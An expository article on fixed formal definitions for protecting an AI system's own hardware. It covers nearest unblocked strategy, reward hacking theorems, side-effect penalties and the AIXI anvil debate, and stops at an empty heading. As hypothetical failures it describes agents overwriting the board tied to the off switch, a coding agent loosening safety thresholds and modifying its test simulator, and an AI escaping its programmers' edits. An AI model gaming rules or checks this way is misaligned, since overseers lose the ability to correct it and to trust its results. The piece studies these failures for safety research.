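# Protecting an AI System's Own Parts by Formal Definition

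## What it means to define and protect a system's own parts

An AI system that acts in the world can damage the parts it runs on. A robot can drive into water and short its processor, and a program with administrator rights can delete the files it runs from. To prevent this, designers can write into the system a formal statement of which parts must keep working. These parts are called protected components, and they can include a processor, a block of memory, the code that evaluates goals, or the off switch. A fixed definition is a formal description of the protected components that the designers write in advance and the system does not revise.

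A definition of this kind may serve a weak system well. The system may later gain a better model of the world, more available actions or a stronger search over those actions (together, capability growth). The same wording may then refer to something else, or permit something its writers never considered. A reinterpretation is a change in what a definition covers or permits while its wording stays the same.

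### Agents outside and inside their world

In decision theory an agent is anything that chooses actions in the light of what it observes. Its world model predicts what will follow from each action. Its utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent takes the action whose expected number is highest:

a* = arg max E[U | a], over all actions a in the available set A.

The self-model is the part of the world model that describes the agent itself. An agent can take account of a protected component only if the component appears in its self-model.

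Many standard theories of rational choice have no self-model. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons and can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic"; the other common name is "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is dualistic. An embedded agent like Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of stuff as everything around it.

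A Cartesian agent cannot break its own parts, so they need no protection, but every real machine is embedded in its environment. An embedded agent also cannot know itself completely because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, a fully detailed self-model would be as big as the whole agent. It has to work with a coarse description, in terms of boards and switches instead of atoms, and designers write their definitions at the same level. Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to scaling up if it keeps behaving well as the system gets better at optimizing. One check they suggest is to imagine the system's objective actually maximized and ask what would happen.

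### Reference, condition and force

Whether a fixed definition protects anything depends on what it picks out, what counts as damage, and what makes the system abide by the definition. This applies to a mathematical ideal as much as to a circuit or a chatbot.

It can be hard to establish a definition's reference, meaning what it picks out. A designer might specify a slot in a rack, a serial number, a range of memory addresses or "whatever computes the goal score". These all pick out the same part on the day of installation, but different things once the system moves its software to another machine. A better world model can disrupt reference more thoroughly if it describes the world in an ontology (a set of objects and states) that the definition does not use. New actions can also cause problems, since an agent that can copy itself may leave the definition attached to only one of several copies.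 A stronger search can find decoys, such as a dummy board that satisfies the description.

The condition in the definition separates damage from ordinary operation. Designers tend to list the kinds of damage they know about, which are mostly the kinds the current system can cause. Any new action may cause a kind that nobody listed, and a stronger search will find unlisted kinds that were possible from the start. A better world model lets the agent foresee breaches it would once have caused by accident, but it also lets the agent predict which harmful acts fall just outside the list.

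Even a definition with perfect reference and a perfect condition protects nothing unless it is enforced. Enforcement can come from a penalty in the utility function, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the search begins, a requirement to prove that a change is harmless, or training. A penalty works only while it outweighs what the agent would gain from a breach, so it weakens as the search finds more rewarding breaches. Penalties and filters are also code on some machine, which an agent could locate with a good enough self-model and rewrite with enough available actions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, note that a reward function could in principle prohibit all such tampering if the description of the state captures its effects. Enforcement through reward therefore still depends on getting the condition right.

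### An illustration: the server-room agent

In a hypothetical example, an agent manages the server room that houses its own hardware. The boards in the racks run its planner, its memory and the program that detects when the off switch is pressed. The agent earns points when the room is cool and there are few alarms. Its designers add a rule, "keep every board seated and powered", with a penalty of 1,000 points for breaking it.

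| Action | Score before penalty | Specified score | Score the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Crack a board | 120 | −880 | −880 |
| Overwrite a board's contents | 110 | 110 | −890 |

At first the agent's search covers only idling and cracking a board. A cracked board gives off no heat and raises no alarms, which is worth 120 points, but it also has no power, so the penalty applies and the agent idles. The rule appears to work. Then the designers install a stronger search, which finds the third option, overwriting a board. An overwritten board sits in its slot with the power on, does no work and stays nearly cold. This earns 110 points without breaching the rule, so the agent overwrites a board, possibly the one that receives the off-switch signal.

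Reference held throughout, since the rule still picked out the right boards, and so did force, since the agent never accepted a breach. The condition failed. A penalty of a million points would have made no difference, because overwriting never triggers it. (The penalty has a limit of its own: some way of cracking boards that earned more than 1,050 points would beat idling even after the deduction.)

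The arithmetic behind this is general. Write U for the specified score and V for the value the designers intended, and let the set of actions grow from A₁ to a larger A₂ that still contains everything in A₁. Then

max U over A₂ ≥ max U over A₁,

because the old best action is still there to take. Nothing similar holds for V at the chosen action. In the server room the best U rises from 50 to 110 while V falls from 50 to −890. The inequality does assume that the agent's estimates stay put; if its world model changes as well, the scores themselves move. A stronger search has the same effect as a larger set, since what matters is which actions the agent in fact considers.

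Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, treats the same divergence as a reason to distrust early tests. It sets V at zero for the case in which nobody runs the AI. Under the same goal criterion, the best policy from a narrow set may have positive V while the best policy from a wide set has negative V. Good behaviour in the narrow setting is therefore not a representative sample of the AI's later behaviour.

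### Nearest unblocked strategy

The general pattern is called the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a case where a decision criterion rates some option X highest, and the designers add a penalty that they believe excludes X. The next-best option is then often X′, the one most like X that does not trigger the penalty. A blog post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, explains that the substitute tends to be so similar because the banned behaviour was probably worth a lot by the agent's own measure, and similar behaviours share most of what made it valuable. For example, overwriting a board removes nearly as much heat as cracking one, so it scores almost as well.

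Arbital illustrates the pattern with an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. It turns to cocaine. When they penalize all known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. When they penalize all psychoactive drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. Each patch works until the AI's options expand again. Finally, the AI finds a way to alter brains directly, and by then the programmers can no longer edit it.

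Arbital gives three preconditions for this. The system has to choose by consequences, or run some other search in which a blocked option leads to a similar one. The domain has to be too rich for anyone to check every similar option. A designer can verify that no other square in noughts and crosses serves the same purpose as the centre, but nobody can check a server room that thoroughly. Finally, the designers must lack an exact statement of what is valuable. Hardware may be an easier case than happiness here, because "This board still runs this program correctly" is far closer to an exact specification than anything anyone has written about human welfare, though "correctly" still leaves a good deal undefined.

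A commenter below the article, addressed there as Paul, accepted most of this but drew a different conclusion. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize something minus an ad hoc penalty, because the approach looks doomed for many reasons, so he took the problem as evidence against the whole approach. The reply was that other designs will probably also turn out to maximize something over a rich space once someone specifies them in detail. Both sides expected the patched maximizer to fail but disagreed about future architectures.

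### How far the formal results reach

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of the server-room failure. In their model, the agent's score covers only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. The proof is an exchange argument. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by giving up a little of that attribute and spending the resources on a scored one. The contents of the boards are such a missing attribute. But the theorem depends on the competition for resources. If blank boards stayed just as warm as busy ones, the agent would have no reason to blank them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that a minimum need not be a bad outcome,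 and their proof that losses can be arbitrarily large requires further conditions.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, where a policy is a complete plan of action for every state. Whether two functions are hackable depends on the set of available policies. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. Over a finite set, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. The board rule and the designers' intention rank idling and cracking the same way, but adding the third option makes them hackable. As another example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never reverses the true order, but a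 score that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

A single reversed pair is enough to fail this strict standard, even if no agent would ever come across it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the definition as clearly too restrictive. A perfect guarantee requires a restricted set of policies, but this result does not establish how often an imperfect rule fails in practice.

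An inaccurate world model can cause the same kind of reversal even when the rule is sound. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy ranks above another under the model but below it under the environment's true dynamics. Apart from degenerate cases, exploitability is unavoidable on large sets of policies. Unlike with rewards, restricting the agent to finitely many policies does not guarantee that the problem can be avoided. An agent with a flawless definition of damage can therefore avoid damage in its model and still wreck a real board. The paper derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of unexploitability holds, so shorter plans provide some safety.

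Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a stronger claim: a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes tends to produce catastrophe. In their example a coding agent for an energy grid receives rewards for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds, and then it modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch either failure after noticing it; there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their theorem puts a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain:

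bits required ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D grows with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. Any given outcome will probably be unattainable, so the objective has to list many alternatives, roughly 1/p of them.

The bound assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the list remains very long. But they are concerned with everything people want, and a protected component is a much smaller target. The point about patches still applies to boards and switches. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that judge actions instead of outcomes, and the paper shows that limiting the agent's capabilities can keep a flawed objective useful.

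### Forbidding every change

A broader rule against any change to any board would protect the overwritten board, but it would also forbid repair. If each board has a 2% chance of failing in any month, its chance of lasting three years is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. In a room of twenty boards with independent failures, an agent that followed the rule perfectly would have fewer than ten working boards left on average, and the chance that all twenty still worked would be about one in two million. Taken literally, the rule would even forbid running a program, since a running program constantly changes the contents of memory.

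Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied this kind of overly broad rule in small simulated worlds. A constraint against ever making the starting state unreachable stops an agent from breaking a vase, but it also stops the agent from making an omelette, however large the reward. A penalty is more flexible because a large enough reward can outweigh it, but its effect depends heavily on which state the agent compares the present one with. When an agent in a conveyor-belt restaurant used the starting state for comparison, it took a dish off the belt to prevent a customer from eating it. Under the same rule, a server-room agent would have reason to obstruct a technician who comes to replace a board. A penalty that depends only on whether the starting state is still reachable is also the same for one broken vase as for a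 hundred. Once one board has burnt out by itself, such a penalty no longer protects the rest.

Krakovna and colleagues got better behaviour by comparing the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its last step, and measuring how many states had become harder to reach. This measure penalises the loss of a board's only copy of its program but not a repair, which is about right. They do not claim a complete solution, and the measure leaves out any state missing from the agent's model.

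A designer might instead keep the broad rule and add an exception for repair. Arbital similarly recommends listing approved strategies instead of forbidden ones. The exception then needs a definition of repair, but reinstalling a board ordinarily starts with overwriting its contents. If the definition counts overwriting alone as repair, the agent can again take the 110-point option. If it requires each procedure to be approved in advance, the agent must leave a board broken when nobody foresaw the fault. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people drafting contracts, who leave gaps because a complete contract is impossible or costs too much to write. It advises designers to plan for a permanent gap between what they specify and what they want.

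## AIXI and the anvil problem

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a formal definition of the most capable learner possible. His survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but more a definition than an algorithm, since no real computer can run it. AIXI already considers every computable environment and searches every plan up to its horizon, so if it still fails to protect its own hardware, more computing power would not fix the problem.

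### How AIXI chooses an action

At each time step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to the environment and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward rₜ. AIXI starts with no information about the environment, so its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its percepts. Each program p runs on a fixed universal computer U, reads the agent's actions as they arrive and outputs percepts.

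The starting weight of a program is 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a program of 1,010 bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of a program of 1,000 bits. This preference for short programs comes from a theory of prediction called Solomonoff induction. As the agent gains experience, it discards every program that would have printed something other than what it saw. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the total weight of the survivors, up to a constant factor, as

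ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all p for which U prints e₁…eₜ on reading a₁…aₜ.

The double bar separates the percepts, which a program has to predict, from the actions, which it receives as given. AIXI then chooses its next action by the rule

aₜ = arg max over aₜ of Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ of Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

Here m is the horizon, the last step whose reward counts. Hutter's fuller versions discount later rewards instead of cutting them off. The rule is easiest to read from the inside out. For each complete future, the agent multiplies the total reward by the weight of the programs that predict that future. At the last step, it sums these products over the possible percepts and keeps the action with the highest sum. It then does the same for each earlier step, back to the present.

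AIXI is uncertain about future percepts, so it sums over them. It has no uncertainty about its future actions, because it assumes that each will be the one the same calculation recommends. A program can describe a broken arm that stays still whatever the agent sends, or crossed wires that make "left" move the arm right. But no term in the rule represents a future in which the hardware that computes the maximum has broken and sends a different action.

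AIXI's hypotheses do not include an exact copy of AIXI. They include only processes that some program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore outside the set. Theorems that assume the true environment is in the set do not apply to such an environment. AIXItl, a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, is itself too large to fit within those limits.

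### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, claimed that both AIXI and AIXItl would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". His reason was that neither can represent an outside event that changes its own computation.

A small hypothetical example shows how the rule could lead there. A robot running AIXI has two steps left. At the first step it can pull a lever for a reward of 1, or drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. At the second step it can pull another lever for a reward of 10. It has never dropped an anvil, and programs with 30% of the total weight predict that doing so brings a reward of 5. Its calculation is

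lever: 1 + 10 = 11
anvil: 0.3 × 5 + 10 = 11.5

and it drops the anvil. The 10 appears in both lines because the rule lets the agent pick its best action at the second step whatever happened at the first. In reality the computer is in pieces and nobody pulls the second lever.

The mistake disappears if enough programs predict that reward stops once the anvil lands. If these programs hold a share q of the weight and the expected 1.5 stays the same, the anvil scores 1.5 + 10(1 − q), which falls below 11 once q exceeds 5%. A program can make this prediction without representing a broken planner, since it only has to print blank observations and zero reward from then on. Much of the debate about the anvil is about whether AIXI would reach a large enough q before it tried the experiment.

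### Sensors and punishments

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the debate as a dialogue. Rob gives Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own, while Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, proposes one repair after another.

Xia first proposes a scanner that reads the state of each of the machine's transistors into the agent's input. The agent could then learn how its circuits relate to its camera image and its movements, and Xia thinks a self-model needs nothing more. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's output but would still compute its future actions as if its memories were intact. Even with an accurate picture of a cracked memory chip, it would not expect to lose any memory. Bensinger is right about the rule for choosing actions. But the scanner might still affect q, because a program that has to explain the transistor readings may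 also predict what happens to the camera signal when the transistors break.

Xia then tries to correct the agent's behaviour without changing its beliefs. Hutter suggests that a human watch the agent and press a button to reward or punish it. The human could deduct a few points as the anvil rises, or add some for each step away from the rim of a volcano, and the agent would learn to avoid death without understanding it. Bensinger objects that some dangers give no warning. An agent can learn to stay away from cliffs, but a mountain-rescue robot has to work beside them, where a single wrong movement may destroy it. Memory tampering is also hard to punish, because the agent may forget the tampering.

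Xia's answer is a long period of supervised training. Engineers would make small, safe changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that the right arm slows down, until the agent could predict which physical changes go with which changes in behaviour. Having met eight deadly things that hurt more as they came closer, it should recognize the ninth, since a Solomonoff inductor is extremely good at generalizing. In *The Problem with AIXI* Bensinger gives three reasons why this might not work:

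- The agent learns what its trainers consider deadly, so it ignores any threat that it expects them to miss.
- It learns to fear small, brief punishments, and may still jump off a cliff if it suspects a large reward at the bottom.
- It notices that punishment comes only when a hand is near the button, and tries the cliff edge when nobody is there.

A larger punishment addresses only the agent's suspicion that there is a reward at the bottom of the cliff. Infinite punishments would not work, because any far-fetched hypothesis with infinite stakes would then dominate the agent's decisions. Bensinger estimates that a finite punishment might have to equal all the reward the agent could still earn, and avoiding it might then govern everything the agent did. In the lever example, an expected punishment of just over half a point would save the computer, but only while the agent expected someone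 to impose it.

### Changing what AIXI can predict

AIXI with a fixed horizon ignores everything after step m, which Xia considers practically the same as expecting to die at that step. But the programmers choose m in advance, and an anvil can fall on AIXI before step m.

A more direct proposal is to delete every hypothesis in which the agent keeps receiving more than the minimum reward after a sign of imminent death, and to rescale the remaining weights. In the lever example, this would raise q to 1. Bensinger answers that AIXI provides no way to write such a rule. The programmers would have to list in advance every sequence of camera pixels the agent might see just before it dies. Even a black-and-white camera with ten rows of ten pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different images, or about 10³⁰. A general rule for recognizing danger in images would shorten the list, but it would miss the kinds of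 danger its writers had not thought of, as the server-room rule missed overwriting.

Xia also suggests deceiving the agent by starting it in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it would expect to return there if it lost the body. Bensinger sees two ways this could go wrong. If the agent is too frightened to test the belief, the fear may spread to harmless things, because the shortest programs that produce both ordinary physics and a hell may differ from ordinary physics in ways nobody can foresee. If the agent does test the belief, it will conclude that some humans once put it in an unpleasant chamber that has no connection to anvils.

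In the last repair, Xia adds a third symbol to the 0s and 1s that make up percepts, a 2 that means DEATH. This is not enough on its own, because the agent would predict more 0s and 1s after the 2. So Xia also deletes every hypothesis in which anything other than a 2 follows a 2, or else admits programs that halt. Bensinger agrees that this is easy to formalize but objects that hypotheses predicting death would have too little weight. The agent has only seen 0s and 1s, and a program that reproduces this history and then prints 2s forever will always be longer than some program that reproduces it and keeps printing 0s and 1s.

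If the death clause takes n bits, and the only rival is the same program without it, the version with the clause gets 1/(2ⁿ + 1) of the total probability. At five bits that is 3%, already too low to stop the robot in the lever example. At twenty bits it is about one in a million.

Xia points out that a good predictor given the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 might well expect a 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that an agent's experience up to the edge of a cliff looks nothing like a countdown, because every earlier run of zeros gave way to a 1 and every earlier punishment ended. He compares the agent to someone who keeps getting burned or cut while making toast one morning, but has no reason to conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

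This reply assumes that the death clause makes a program longer. But a program that simulates the robot's surroundings, including its camera, cables and computer, might print blank percepts after the anvil falls without any special clause. It would then need extra bits to keep the picture running after the camera had broken. A commenter called Cyan asked Bensinger why he was so sure that the mistaken view takes fewer bits than the correct one. Bensinger also overstates his case when he says that death is missing from AIXI's hypotheses, because the standard weights already allow for percepts that end. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies.

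Xia finally argues that AIXI's hypotheses include every computable reasoner, including one that understands its own embodiment, and that AIXI will come to rely on that reasoner if it predicts better. Bensinger answers that the reasoner would have to predict the percepts so far better than other programs, but shorter programs can imitate it perfectly on those percepts and then predict something different about the anvil. He proposes instead giving the agent bridge hypotheses, which are revisable guesses about how its experiences correspond to physical states, though he admits that he has no formal version.

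### Definitions of parts and trained aversions

The punishments, the supervised training and the simulated hell all train an aversion without describing a protected component. The engineers do specify components for the scanner when they decide which transistors it reads, but the scanner has no condition for damage and no penalty.

The deletion rule gives a fixed definition of the percepts that come just before death, and the DEATH symbol gives one of death itself. Neither defines a processor or a memory chip. Defining hardware would be hard because AIXI's only terms are actions, percepts and programs. The best-fitting program may represent the hardware in an unfamiliar form or leave it out, so designers who want to protect "this processor" have no fixed object in the formalism for the phrase to refer to.

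Several commenters suggested ways around this. One, commenting on *The Problem with AIXI*, proposed a utility function that drops to zero if a certain computer stops working, or if anything overwrites certain bits without first passing a sanity check. Someone replied that this agent would probably leave the anvil alone but would not improve itself either. A ban on every change causes the same problem in the server room. Another commenter, jimrandomh, wanted to define utility over the agent's world model instead of its inputs, so that the agent could find itself in the model. Others doubted that anyone knew how to write a program that could locate a copy of itself in an arbitrary simulated universe.

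In a discussion of Yudkowsky's claim, a commenter suggested building a sense of self into AIXI's prior, with a rule that all future reward is zero unless certain parts of the physical world survive. This rule is a fixed definition of protected components. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, replied that formalizing it would be far from trivial. Someone would have to specify which parts the agent should preserve and what preserving them means, for an agent that does not assume our laws of physics.

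Wyeth thinks pain signals could do the same job. Designers would fit the robot with sensors that lower its reward when its body is at risk, and the agent would learn to avoid the signals long before it knew what they meant. The designers wouldn't have to explain to the agent what its body is, but they would still have to decide where to put the sensors, and that choice would define the protected parts. The definition would cover only the damage that the sensors register, and only while they stayed connected.

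### What AIXI could learn from experience

Bensinger sent his drafts to three AIXI researchers and published their replies anonymously. One saw no real difference between an end to all percepts and an endless percept of "nothing" with the worst possible reward, which AIXI can certainly predict. The researcher also considered a fault that changes the agent's actions in a computable way to be just another environment, in which choosing one action has the effect of a different one. AIXI might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this was bad, the reply argued, but so might any learner, and knowing its own algorithm would not help. The researcher added that AIXI explores no more than is rational, so it might be easier to raise than a teenager, though controlling it for long periods could be very hard.

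Another of the three expected an embodied AIXI to observe its own body and build a model good enough for thinking about self-modification. This researcher estimated that AIXI would initially assign a probability of about 2^(−K(t)) to dying at step t, where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints t. The researcher thought that suitable experience could bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1, and that the question deserved a formal proof or disproof.

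These replies answer the claim that AIXI cannot represent the loss of its hardware, but they leave open where it would get the suitable experience, since an agent cannot survive a series of fatal anvils and learn from them. A commenter called itaibn0 suggested a case in which a single AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share all their data. Each time it lost a machine, the agent would find that it could no longer see or act in that place. It could then expect that losing every machine would leave it unable to see or act anywhere.

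A reply questioned whether the agent would care about losing machines, since it might treat them only as useful allies. Itaibn0 answered that an agent should protect a reliable ally as it protects its own parts, and that if losing machines did not hinder its goals, even an agent with a perfect self-model would have no reason to save them. This seems right, so the agent could learn the value of its cameras and arms by ordinary induction. But it could not learn the value of its planner this way, because the other machines keep the calculation going after each loss, and the agent never sees what happens when the calculation stops. Itaibn0 also left out the case in which someone cuts the communication lines, because the agent would then split into several.

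Hutter's own view leads to a similar limit. According to Wyeth's comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice, because the agent will watch itself act. It will see its hand holding the pen and the words appearing on the paper, and build a model of its hardware from what it sees. Wyeth adds that this model may leave out the part that produces and stores the actions, which is probably the part a designer would most want to protect.

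Both sides cite human behaviour as evidence. People do not drop anvils on their heads, and Bensinger takes this as a sign that a better method of reasoning exists. Cyan replied that his children would have killed or maimed themselves in just that way if their parents had not watched them. A commenter on Wyeth's work pointed out that some people who cannot feel pain blind themselves, jump off roofs or walk on an injured foot until they lose the leg. Pain and parental supervision may therefore protect people as much as an accurate self-model does, which supports the idea of training AIXI but makes human behaviour weaker evidence for Bensinger's alternative.

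### Wyeth's recomputed actions

Wyeth's most detailed answer starts from a gap in the standard definition of AIXI. The definition fixes what AIXI does after histories it could have produced itself, but not what it should do off-policy, meaning after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. Such a history could arise if engineers put electrodes into the hardware.

The obvious extension is for AIXI to take the recorded actions as given and choose the best next action. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a foolish friend who has been playing badly. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. Suppose AIXI would have chosen "left", but an electrode makes it send "right", and the camera shows the arm moving right. The recorded action matches the camera image, so AIXI learns nothing about electrodes. Wyeth accepts that this version might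 still have the anvil problem.

In his alternative, AIXI ignores the recorded actions and works out afresh what it would have done at every earlier step:

a*ₜ = π(a*₁e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁).

Here π is AIXI's rule for choosing an action from a history, and a*ₜ is the recomputed action at step t. The agent judges its hypotheses against the recomputed actions and the percepts it remembers. In the electrode case, the recomputed action is "left", but the camera shows the arm going right. This mismatch rules out programs that can't account for it, so programs that describe the electrode's effect gain weight.

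Wyeth proves that this version copes with tampering as well as AIXI copes with any environment. Let μ be the real environment and f a computable rule that changes the agent's actions before they take effect. Every sequence of percepts has the same probability for the tampered agent in μ as for an untampered AIXI in a modified environment that applies f to each action it receives. The two therefore earn the same expected reward.

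The step from electrodes to anvils is informal. Engineers first let the agent learn about the outside world, and they tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. The effects of the tampering follow from physics, so a program that already describes the physics needs few extra bits to describe the tampering. That program should also predict that a falling anvil would permanently corrupt the agent's actions and perhaps leave it with zero reward from then on. Once the engineers release the agent, it has a strong reason to leave the anvil alone, although it still cannot literally believe that its choices depend on its hardware. In the lever example, the training raises q without destroying anything.

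Xia's magnet and fuse rest on much the same idea. Bensinger's worry about the punishment button applies less to Wyeth's version, because tampering that spoils the agent's actions reduces its reward even when nobody is watching. Wyeth's version still depends on the engineers to choose informative experiments and to keep the agent away from real anvils in the meantime. It also needs intact records, because the agent recomputes its actions from the percepts it remembers and would recompute the wrong actions if tampering altered those memories.

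Wyeth does not claim to have solved every problem of embedded agency. A real machine can only approximate AIXI, though it does so better with more computing power. An improved version may mistake its earlier, poorer choices for the results of tampering, and might then conclude that more computing power protects it from tampering. Wyeth thinks this could happen under some methods of approximation but has not been able to prove it. If he is right, the agent would change what it counts as damage as it became more capable, even though its definition of damage stayed the same.

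### How strong the anvil argument is

The formal part of the argument is sound. AIXI's decision rule cannot represent a broken planner, and theorems that assume the true environment is among its hypotheses do not apply to a world that contains AIXI's own hardware. The strongest guarantees for agents of this kind also assume that the agent can recover from early losses, which it cannot do once an anvil has destroyed it.

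AIXI would not necessarily destroy itself. No embedded agent has a complete self-model, and an incomplete one might be enough to keep the anvil off the computer. Bensinger's argument depends on the claim that programs in which experience continues are shorter than programs in which it stops. He gives reasons to expect this but doesn't prove it, and whether it is true depends partly on the choice of the universal computer U. Changing U can lengthen or shorten programs by a fixed number of bits, and a difference of five bits was enough to decide the lever example. The claim is most plausible for an agent that has never seen any of its hardware fail, and much less plausible for one that has watched engineers switch off its cameras, slow its arms and interfere with its choices.

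The defence also has gaps. Wyeth's theorem covers tampering that the agent survives, and he extends it to destruction only by informal argument. Wyeth and Hutter have since begun to prove what a variant that also predicts its own actions can learn. Wyeth himself says only that nobody can assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, and that this does not prove it would do the opposite. Bensinger accepted that the question remained open, writing that his criticism was "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

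## Universal agents that can represent death and changes to their own code

Martin and colleagues proposed representing death in AIXI as the probability that it leaves unassigned when some of its programs stop printing. The AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring built a series of models in which the environment can rewrite an agent's code, alter its memory, or do all of its computing. Representing death and tampering mathematically makes it possible to work out what a universal agent would protect.

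### Missing probability as death

An ordinary probability distribution over sequences divides the probability of each beginning among its possible continuations and leaves nothing over. A semimeasure may leave a remainder. If ν(x) is the probability that a sequence begins with x, a semimeasure has to satisfy

ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xy), over all possible next symbols y,

with a value of at most 1 for the empty sequence. AIXI needs semimeasures because no algorithm can separate the programs that print forever from those that fall silent, so its mixture has to include both kinds. After a history h and an action a, the missing probability is

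L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), over all percepts e.

If one percept has probability 0.7, another has 0.2 and no others are possible, L is 0.1.

Martin and colleagues define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more percepts. AIXI's policy chooses an action based on a history that ends in a percept, so without a new percept it has no next action. The value of a policy is a probability-weighted sum of rewards, and a future without percepts adds nothing to that sum, so death has a value of zero. They prove that the agent would behave the same way with an explicit "death percept" that has the probability that no percept arrives, carries zero reward and repeats forever. A DEATH symbol like the one Xia proposed would therefore not change the agent's behaviour if it had this probability and reward.

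Used as a definition of damage, this covers the exchange of percepts and actions but no particular component. A robot that loses an arm and half its memory still counts as alive as long as it receives percepts.

The fixed value of zero also has an odd effect. Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. But suppose an agent can live for ten more steps at a reward of 0.6 each, or take an action that kills it immediately:

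| Rewards | Live for ten steps | Die now |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 |
| After subtracting 1 from each | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 | 0 |

The agent chooses life in the first row and death in the second. Martin and colleagues prove both results for AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment. With non-negative rewards, it avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has a value above zero, but with negative rewards it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Designers who switched from a reward scale of 0 to 1 to one of −1 to 0, believing the two equivalent, would give the agent a reason to destroy its hardware instead of protecting it. They could prevent this by modelling death explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others.

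Martin and colleagues suggest that the effect might serve as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, and the designers would not have to specify a condition that the agent could get around. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that a safe way for it to self-destruct would be hard to design. Getting any work out of such an agent would also be hard, since it would use the first off switch it could reach.

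### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying from experience, which contains only steps that it survived. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two hypotheses. Under the first, it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. The second predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but no deaths. Each step survived multiplies the relative weight of the first hypothesis by 0.9. After twenty steps, the agent gives that hypothesis only 11% of its belief, and its estimated chance of dying at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1%, even if the first hypothesis is true and the real chance is still 10%.

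Martin and colleagues prove that the weight of a risky environment never rises relative to that of its safe counterpart. They also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero as the agent continues to survive, whatever the true risk. Only the agent's own death could correct this error, and the agent cannot learn after it dies.

The result does not extend to actions the agent avoids. If it believes that jumping off a cliff is fatal, it never jumps, so it never collects misleading evidence that jumping is safe. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

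This is relevant to the hope that suitable experience would teach AIXI to avoid the anvil. Bensinger's mountain-rescue robot would grow more confident each time it returned safely from the cliffs. Wyeth's training with electrodes partly avoids this problem, because the agent sees the tampering disrupt its actions instead of surviving a danger that leaves no trace.

### Missing probability as ignorance

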